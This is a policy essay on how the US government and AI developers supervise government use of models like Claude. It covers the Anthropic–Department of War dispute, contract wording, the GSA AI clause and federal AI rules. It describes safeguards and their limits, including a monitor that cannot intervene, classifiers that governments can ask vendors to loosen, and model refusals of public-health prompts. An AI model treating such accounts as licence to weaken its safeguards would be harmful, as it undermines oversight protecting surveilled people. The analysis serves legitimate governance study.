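# Oversight of government use of dual-use AI: government self-supervision and developer enforcement of usage policies

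## The two ways of supervising government use of AI

Dual-use AI is a general-purpose AI model that can be used for ordinary civilian work and also for surveillance, cyber operations or warfare. A model that can summarise insurance claims can also summarise intercepted phone calls, so a spy agency can buy much the same product as an insurer. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. They use it for tasks that include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

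The government can check how its officials use a dual-use AI model, and the company that made the model can do some of the checking too. Self-supervision is the executive branch's oversight of an agency's AI use through its rules, lawyers, reviewers and inspectors general (officials inside an agency who audit and investigate it and report to its head and to Congress). Most developers publish a usage policy, which lists the uses a customer agrees to avoid. Developer enforcement is whatever the company does to detect, refuse or stop those uses.

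Government self-supervision and developer enforcement can operate at the same time. For most of 2025, staff at the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) used Claude under both the department's own rules and Anthropic's. In early 2026, the department and Anthropic fell out over whether a supplier should be able to restrict uses that the law allows.

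### An analyst's request

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency gives the model four hundred intercepted messages between members of a foreign militia and asks for two pages on who is talking to whom and what they plan. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed this. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy in force in January 2026 permitted foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. An agency lawyer would presumably also allow the request if the agency had intercepted the messages lawfully.

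The agency might instead have bought location and browsing records for everyone in Ohio from a data broker, and the analyst might use nearly the same words to ask for a profile of each person. Anthropic's policy forbids this request because it is mass domestic surveillance, the large-scale collection or analysis of information about a country's own residents without individual suspicion. It is less clear whether the law forbids it. Amodei argues that the government may buy such records without a warrant, and that the law has not caught up with what AI can do with them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a rival developer's account of its own deal, says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Both companies could be right if they define the term differently, and its exact scope remains in dispute.

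The choice of supervisor matters most for the Ohio file. If Amodei reads the law correctly, a government reviewer could apply it faithfully and still approve the request, and only the developer's usage policy would forbid it. Both the law and the usage policy forbid a plainly illegal wiretap, so in that case the developer adds at most a second check.

### What any supervision needs

Supervision of any kind needs four things, and a rule on paper is the easiest of them to get.

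- A rule has to separate the Ohio request from the militia request. For self-supervision the rule comes from the Constitution, statutes, executive orders and the department's own directives. For a developer it comes from the usage policy, once the customer has agreed to it.
- Someone has to see what the analyst does. This could be her supervisor, an auditor who reads the logs, or a company engineer alerted by a program that scores each prompt. If she is the only person who knows about the request, the rule depends on her conscience.
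- Whoever sees it needs a motive to act. The reviewer's superiors may have ordered the profiles. The company may have a large contract to lose, or a reputation with its other customers to protect.
- There has to be a remedy, which is to say something the person can do about it: block the request, cut off the analyst's access, discipline her, report the matter to Congress, end the contract.

A supervisor needs both a motive to enforce the rules and access to records of how the AI is used, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Anthropic had a clear rule on surveillance and some motive to enforce it, since it told the department that giving up the rule would betray the purpose for which its founders set up the company. But it could not see what the department's analysts typed. An agency's own reviewers have much better access to the logs, but many of them answer to the people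 who ordered the work. Much of the disagreement over the two arrangements is about whether it is easier to give developers access or to make agency reviewers independent.

### Three things people call developer enforcement

"Developer enforcement" can mean a contract term, a technical block or a withdrawal of service, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Anthropic's limits at the department were contract terms, which are promises by the customer. The California district court called the usage policy there "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Claude Gov, the family of Claude versions that Anthropic makes for national security customers, includes a small monitoring program that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene. If the analyst had run the Ohio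 file, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else, such as a partner firm or a newspaper.

A developer can block requests technically by training the model to refuse them or by running a safety classifier, a separate program that scores the model's inputs or outputs for forbidden content and may block them. The commercial version of Claude has both protections, and they can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to get the agency a usable model. The California district court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

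By its own account, OpenAI relies much more on blocks. It says that it runs the model for the department only in the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around it, updates the classifiers itself and involves security-cleared staff, so that it can verify independently whether anyone crosses its limits. Outsiders cannot inspect this arrangement. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, though critical, treats this technical control as the strongest part of OpenAI's case, stronger than the contract wording. A block's independence also depends on who controls its settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which gives the government considerable control over the block.

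The line between a contractual promise and a technical block is less clear than this suggests. Training shapes what a model will and won't do before any customer uses it, and some of the protections in commercial Claude also exist in Claude Gov. A second federal court emphasized this point in September 2026. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". "Purely contractual" is therefore a fair description of Anthropic's usage policy at the department, but not of everything that Claude Gov declines to do.

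Withdrawal of service is the bluntest of the three, because it ends a customer's good uses along with its bad ones. The militia summaries would stop along with the Ohio profiles. OpenAI says that it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, and that it does not expect this to happen. How quickly withdrawal takes effect depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts the model can presumably switch it off. Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and on the undisputed evidence it can't alter or shut down a deployed model. It could, however, decline to supply the next one.

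### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Nobody at the department seems to have considered this a problem at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force.

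In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic said it would prototype AI capabilities for national security under its two-year agreement.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit Claude "for all lawful uses". Such a contract term, called an any-lawful-use clause, lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), one party's account, dates the demand to September and describes it as an abrupt change of position. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy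 by ordering that "any lawful use" language be put into every department contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, for different reasons. On surveillance, Amodei wrote to the department that AI changes what is possible in ways existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. The company objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei said in his public statement that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The reliability objection could lapse as models improve, whereas the one about surveillance would, if anything, get stronger.

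The department's complaint was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He called this an approval role in military decisions. Anthropic denies asking for such a role. The two accounts may describe the same offer. A company that grants exceptions on request is more flexible than one that grants none, but the department would have to consult it during an operation. The California district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

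Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, who was present, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a procurement decision that excludes a supplier's products from covered government systems on security grounds. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security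 and the second that it was essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive on X. He ordered the designation, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

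The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's memorandum supporting the designation is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here." Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, and federal courts have since reached opposite results on the two designations. The letter was much narrower than the post on X. It concerned the department's national security systems (computer systems used for intelligence, military or classified work). In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the letter as leaving contractors free to use Claude for anything outside their work for the department.

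### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth's remark about other vendors had some basis. Claude had been the only model available on the military's most sensitive classified systems, but the day before the meeting, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had signed an agreement to put its Grok model on them and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's agreement late on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but with written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and with its own safety software in place.

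Google followed in April with a deal for "all lawful use" that is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the company "can't veto usage", Axios reported. The War Department then announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

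If the analyst with the Ohio file uses a model under a contract that allows any lawful use, with no further restrictions, the only question is whether her agency's lawyers think the request is legal. If she uses OpenAI's model, a classifier might also flag the request, and the company could in principle respond. However, OpenAI said on 2 March that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before they could use its services.

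## How contracts define the permitted uses

The request for a profile of everyone in Ohio is a useful test of contract wording because lawyers can disagree about whether it is legal. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy this data and resell it in bulk. Each record usually carries an advertising number instead of a name, but this offers little protection because an analyst can identify a phone's owner from where it is at night and during the working day. Analysts could always do this for a single phone, but with a dual-use model they can request it for a whole state, along with where each person worships, which clinics they visit and whom they meet.

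The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant to get seven days or more of someone's location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a broker. Government lawyers could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to approve the Ohio request.

So it makes sense to judge a contractual limit by whether it still forbids the profiles after the agency's lawyer has approved them. If it does, it binds independently of the law. Otherwise, it only restates the law. A restatement has some value, since it can make an illegal act a breach of contract as well and give the supplier grounds to terminate, but it doesn't help with uses the law doesn't address.

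### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's general usage policy bars its ordinary customers from tracking a person's physical location without that person's consent, even if the tracking is legal. Few phone owners would recognise accepting an app's terms as consent to a government profile, though a broker might argue that it is.

In June 2024 Anthropic began making exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. Its policy for the Department of War was even less restrictive, and during negotiations Anthropic offered to keep only its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

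Both limits pass the test. The surveillance limit forbids the Ohio profiles even if all the department's lawyers think they are legal. The weapons limit forbids systems that senior officials can approve under Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapons.

However, the surveillance limit covers less than the general policy does. Suppose the analyst drops the statewide request and asks for profiles of forty people whose phones were at a demonstration in Columbus. The general policy forbids this because none of the forty agreed to it, but forty profiles may not amount to *mass* surveillance. Anthropic could argue that the agency had to collect everyone's movements to find the forty, while the department could argue that "mass" refers to the number of people profiled, and that forty is not many. The phrase allows either reading, and a company that could not see the request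 would have trouble even raising the question.

### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 set out a department-wide AI strategy. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave the under secretary responsible for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put the "any lawful use" language into the contracts.

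A supplier that accepts this language gives up its usage policy in exchange for the government's promise to do what it was already required to do. Once the agency's lawyer approves the Ohio profiles, the agency doesn't need to ask the supplier or tell it afterwards.

The wording has a practical justification, apart from the argument about who should control military decisions. The department buys models from many companies. If each company kept its own policy, an analyst who moved a task from one model to another would have to know both policies, because one might forbid a request that the other allows. A single legal standard avoids this problem, and government lawyers already know how to apply it.

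xAI's and Google's terms are known mostly from press reports, and no independent limit in xAI's terms is publicly known. Google reportedly promised to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which matters for the Ohio file. If one of Google's filters blocked the profiles but the department's lawyers considered the profiles legal, the department could ask Google to loosen the filter, and Google would find it hard to refuse. The department's later agreements are for "lawful operational use", but it is unclear whether "operational" narrows the permitted uses.

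### OpenAI's terms and the March amendment

OpenAI published the central passages of its contract, so outsiders can check more closely what its written limits add to "all lawful purposes".

The limit on weapons bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restates existing rules, so if the department stopped requiring human control for a class of weapon, the limit would no longer cover that class.

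The original passage on surveillance had the same weakness. It committed the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the statutes on intelligence, Executive Order 12333 (the presidential order that governs the intelligence agencies) and the department's own directives. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that ban to the same authorities. A lawyer who had approved the Ohio request under those authorities would have had little reason to reconsider because of this passage. A limit on how long the agency keeps the profiles, or a supervisor's signature on each query, would count as a constraint, which would answer any worry she might have had about the word "unconstrained".

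Critics made much the same complaint within days, and on 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which closely describes the Ohio file. Taken at face value, the amendment forbids the profiles even if the data is bought legally, making it the strongest limit any of Anthropic's competitors is publicly known to have obtained.

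The department could still argue that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal, because it opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI could reply that the passage about bought data would then have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, though no court has ruled on the question.

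The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. Suppose the analyst loads the Ohio file to look for six phones that have also been to a militia's camp abroad. To find out whom the six owners deal with, the model profiles several thousand of their neighbours and colleagues. The department could say that it deliberately tracked only the six suspects and picked up the others incidentally. The amendment's protection is also limited to "U.S. persons", a term that in surveillance law covers individuals only if they are citizens or permanent residents. It probably excludes a foreign student living in Ohio on a visa.

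OpenAI also claims that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so relaxing those laws later would not loosen the contract's limits. If so, even the passages that restate the law have some independent force, because they preserve the rules of early 2026. The published text partly supports this claim. It gives the date of the version of Directive 3000.09 that applies, but it cites the surveillance statutes and the executive order without specifying a version. Even if the contract fixes the text of a rule, the department's lawyers could still change how they interpret it.

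### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, and in 2026 it tried to write a common clause for AI. Suppose the Ohio file now belongs to a federal police agency, which orders a model through GSA.

GSA issued the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A usage policy is discretionary in the ordinary sense, since no law requires the company to have one.

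The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A supplier would have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy, or delete an instruction to the same effect, but could have kept any refusals that came from training. The filter would no longer have blocked the police agency's profiles, but the model might still have refused to write them.

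Under the draft, the clause would also have overridden any conflicting policy, term or commercial agreement of the contractor. It would likewise have overridden the policies of a "service provider", meaning a company that supplies or runs the AI without being a party to the contract. This covers the common arrangement in which a reseller signs with the government and the developer signs only with the reseller. The government contract would have overridden the developer's usage policy even though the developer never signed that contract, and the reseller would have been responsible for the developer's compliance. According to *AI for Government* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the clause would even have displaced sellers' terms that the government had already accepted.

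A supplier could avoid these terms only by agreement with the agency placing an order. The two could revise certain paragraphs, including the one that contained the licence and the ban on refusals. A supplier with enough bargaining power could have restored its limit on profiling this way, but it would have had to negotiate separately with each agency it wanted to restrain.

#### The June draft

Suppliers objected to the breadth of the licence, among other things, and GSA published a revised draft for comment on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence was limited to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the commercially available features that the work required.

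Under this version, whether the licence covers the Ohio profiles depends on what the agency ordered. If it ordered a chatbot to answer questions about its own forms, the licence doesn't cover the profiles, even if they are legal, but it does if the agency ordered analysis of commercial location data. In that case, the supplier's usage policy might still forbid them, but the clause would probably override the policy, because the June draft kept the rule that the clause takes precedence over a supplier's commercial terms. The supplier could at least anticipate this, because it can read the scope of work before it accepts the order.

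The reference to commercially available features may also have allowed suppliers to keep their models' refusals. If the model on general sale refuses to profile people from location data, the agency has presumably licensed a model that does the same, and GSA no longer required the supplier to provide one that refuses fewer requests.

Under the June draft, an official who disliked a model's refusal could no longer call it a breach of the licence, but another part of the draft perhaps still allowed the official to call it biased. That part required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed a set of "unbiased AI principles", where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues warned that this had practical implications for suppliers with built-in safety or content-moderation policies, and advised contractors to keep a record of cases in which commercial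 models declined government-relevant queries.

The June draft also removed the option to revise paragraphs for individual orders. Any adjustment now required written authorisation from the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government.

#### The final clause

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October, and kept the precedence rule. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. GSA did soften the surrounding text. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) quotes a statement that the clause "supplements, and does not replace or modify" the government's standard terms for commercial purchases.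 GSA also added an exception for applicable law, regulation and mandatory government clauses. Neither change exempts a usage policy from the precedence rule, because a usage policy is neither a law nor a government clause.

The precedence rule applies only where there is a conflict, so its effect on a usage policy depends on the rest of the clause. The March licence would have conflicted with almost any ban on a lawful use. The September clause also contains a licence, which the Legal 500's paragraph-by-paragraph guide, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), describes simply as a licence to use the model. The guide does not mention a return of the "any lawful" wording or of the ban on refusals. If the licence is still limited to the scope of the order, as it was in June, the precedence rule overrides a usage policy only for uses that the order covers.

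So the hardest cases are probably those in which the order is vague. Suppose the police agency ordered "data analysis services" and then uploaded the Ohio file. The agency would argue that profiling is data analysis, so the licence covers it and overrides the supplier's conflicting ban. The supplier would argue that its policy describes the product on offer, which never included profiling of residents, so there is no conflict. A supplier that cares about the limit would do better to write it into the order than to rely on its standard terms.

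The final clause also has a narrower reach, applying only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. According to Mondaq, it does not apply if a contractor uses a model only in internal systems that the government neither buys nor accesses. If the police agency gave a consultancy the Ohio file and asked for finished profiles, and the consultancy made them with a commercial model in its own office, the GSA clause would generally not apply and the developer's ordinary usage policy would bind the consultancy in full. The consultancy could therefore breach the developer's terms by making profiles that the agency might be permitted to make itself. A contracting officer can close this gap by specifying that the clause applies anyway.

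Other provisions give the buyer more control and more information. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the government's right "to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. The supplier must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. So GSA treats these constraints as something a buyer would want to know about, even though its own clause takes precedence over the supplier's policies. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a requirement that the model give the government reasonable means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If the police agency ran the Ohio file through a model that worked in several steps, the system would have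 to give the agency a summary of its recorded steps, which the agency's own reviewers could use.

Civil society groups mostly welcomed the changes. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, who called the final version "a significant improvement" but thought it still left an official a little room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". GSA had cut most of the language about unbiased AI but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. An official who wanted to might be able to apply the phrase to a model that declined the Ohio request and commented on privacy.

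The clause may well change again. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its normal acquisition rules that doesn't require full rulemaking. It remains in effect until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal regulation after another round of public comment. It applies to new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

### Who decides what is lawful

Under most of these wordings, a lawyer at the agency answers the question about the Ohio file. The lawyer advises the people who want the profiles, usually in private, and the supplier doesn't see the advice.

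The department has already taken a position on part of the question. In January 2021 its Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial location data. Under the agency's own safeguards, staff needed special permission to search the American part of the data, and had received it five times in two and a half years. But the public learned of the agency's legal view only because a senator had asked. An analyst with the Ohio file would already have a favourable legal opinion on the purchase. She would still need one on whether the agency may profile everybody in the file, and the agency would not have to publish it.

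Secret interpretation can greatly expand what counts as "lawful". After 2006 the government relied on a statute that let it demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and it interpreted "relevant" to include the call records of nearly everyone in the United States. A court that sits in secret accepted this reading. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the programme to the public in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. A supplier with an any-lawful-use clause in 2012 could not have learned about the programme and would have had no grounds to object to it.

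Many of the relevant limits are also executive branch rules rather than statutes. The secretary can rewrite a department directive, and the president can replace an executive order and may not need to do so openly. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the gist of a Justice Department opinion on Executive Order 12333. According to the opinion, a president who departs from an executive order need not issue a new one, because the departure itself modifies or waives the old one. OpenAI's terms rely on this order. If the executive branch relaxed a rule on bought data, a contract that allowed any lawful use would immediately allow more, with no change to its text.

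A supplier's policy can also change. Anthropic loosened its own for government customers more than once before it reached two limits it would not give up, and a company with new owners or less money might give up even those. The law can become stricter as well as more permissive. If Congress required a warrant for bought location data, every any-lawful-use contract, including xAI's and Google's, would forbid the warrantless Ohio profiles without any supplier having to negotiate. The House passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

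## How the US government supervises its own use

If a contract allows any lawful use, government officials have to make sure each use is lawful. Which officials do this, and which rules they follow, depends a good deal on which computer holds the Ohio file. A federal police agency that runs the profiles on its ordinary office network must follow published rules on AI. An intelligence agency that runs them on a classified network is exempt from nearly all of those rules, and its analysts follow older rules on spying that weren't written with AI in mind.

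### Civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage themselves. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets its rules for civilian AI. Each agency must name a Chief AI Officer and identify which of its uses of AI are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services.

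OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. In law enforcement, these include identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media and tracking people's physical location. The police agency's Ohio profiles fall under at least one of these purposes and probably two.

An official can rebut the presumption by writing to the Chief AI Officer. The police agency might argue that the profiles only give its detectives leads, and that a detective still decides whom to investigate. OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. But a detective's control over the decision isn't enough to rebut the presumption, because under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The outcome depends on how heavily the detectives rely on the profiles, and the agency itself describes this. The Chief AI Officer can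 reopen the question at any time, and OMB can ask for the paperwork.

If the profiles do count as high-impact, the agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before using it, under conditions close to real ones. An agency that can't inspect the model can send it queries and study the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the quality of the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
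3. Monitor the system in use, including for breaches of privacy law.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

The appeal would do little for people in Ohio, because those whom the police profile and then ignore never find out, while people who lose a benefit usually do and can object. The impact assessment is more useful, since somebody has to write down why the agency needs the profiles. However, the reviewer works for the same agency, and OMB encourages agencies to let the official accountable for the mission's outcome accept the risk. That official could be the head of the unit that wants the profiles.

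Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply unless it has a waiver or is a pilot. Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice, after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. The police agency could make the second argument whenever testing threatened to delay an urgent investigation. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary.

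A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it, but the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical threshold for "limited", so three months of profiling in one Ohio county would seem to qualify as limited.

Much therefore depends on an officer whose job also includes promoting AI. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet on the new rules that describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The officer can still refuse a waiver, and having to publish the reasons gives the officer some incentive to be careful. But an officer who refuses too many waivers will look bad at promoting AI.

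The public can see part of this in the AI use inventories that most agencies publish at least once a year. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites a report of more than 3,000 uses for 2025 and notes that auditors have found inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Even an accurate inventory lists kinds of use, not individual requests. A reader might learn that the police agency analyses location data with AI, but not whether it profiled six people or the whole state.

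Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest looking for signs of AI writing in official documents, which doesn't require the government's cooperation. They found statistically significant signs in four of ten American and Chinese sources by 2026. This method can show that an office uses a language model, but not what the office asks it.

### National security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI in a national security system. This exemption depends on the system, not on whose data it holds, so if the police agency handed the Ohio file to an intelligence agency with a classified network, the minimum practices would no longer apply. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices on their other systems either, though OMB encourages them to. The Department of War is only partly exempt. A military hospital that diagnoses patients with AI has to follow the practices, for instance, but the department doesn't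 have to list individual uses in a public inventory.

Until June 2026, a parallel set of rules covered the exempt systems. In October 2024, President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, or NSM-25. The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long and covered much besides restrictions, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes. Most of the restrictions were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security.

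The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech and assembly, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies could not use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. For other risky uses, the framework required assessments and monitoring similar to those for civilian agencies, and again let Chief AI Officers grant waivers.

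The ban on profiling people for exercising their rights would have barred the analyst from profiling the forty people at the demonstration in Columbus, if the demonstration was her only reason. It probably wouldn't have barred her from profiling everyone in Ohio, since she would not have picked them for anything they had said or done. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance clearly forbids the statewide profiles but may allow profiles of the forty demonstrators. During the part of 2025 when both sets of rules applied at the department, each covered a case that the other might have missed.

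NSM-25 is no longer in force, and the framework almost certainly isn't either. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but the framework is closely associated with NSM-25, which ordered its creation. An agency could keep the old prohibitions as its own policy, though NSPM-11 doesn't require this.

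NSPM-11 has a much shorter list. It bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban only restates existing law, so it adds nothing once an agency's lawyers have approved the Ohio request. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. They must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's approval, which leaves more of the checking to the government.

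The president gave officials until 3 September to write a new policy, including reporting requirements, for AI in national security systems. The policy is supposed to match civilian rules such as M-25-21 as closely as is appropriate. If it does, an intelligence agency would need an impact assessment for the Ohio profiles. The president also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so outsiders may not be able to read all of the rules.

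The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC disagreed and described the new memorandum, NSPM-11, as removing guardrails (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious administration. EPIC seems right about what agencies may do with AI, because a list of specific prohibitions is gone. Klare's reading better fits the parts of NSPM-11 on testing, reliability and security, but those parts help ensure that a system does what officials want without limiting what they may use it for.

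The Department of War also issued its own six "responsible AI" tenets in 2021. They call for oversight across the department and real-time monitoring of AI systems. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for Congress's audit office, said they are not binding because they are in a memo rather than a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the tenets to staff had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

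### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense has a firmer rule for weapons. Suppose a company offers the army a small drone that circles an area, recognises tanks and dives into them without a human's approval. Because the drone selects and engages its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09.

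The company has to design the drone so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. A commander who knows that the only vehicles in a valley are enemy tanks and sends the drone there for one hour may have already exercised enough judgment. An operator might need to approve each attack if the same drone were sent over a town full of buses and ambulances. The directive doesn't specify what level is "appropriate", which lets officials adapt the standard to the weapon and the place but makes it hard for anyone else to show that officials have set the level too low.

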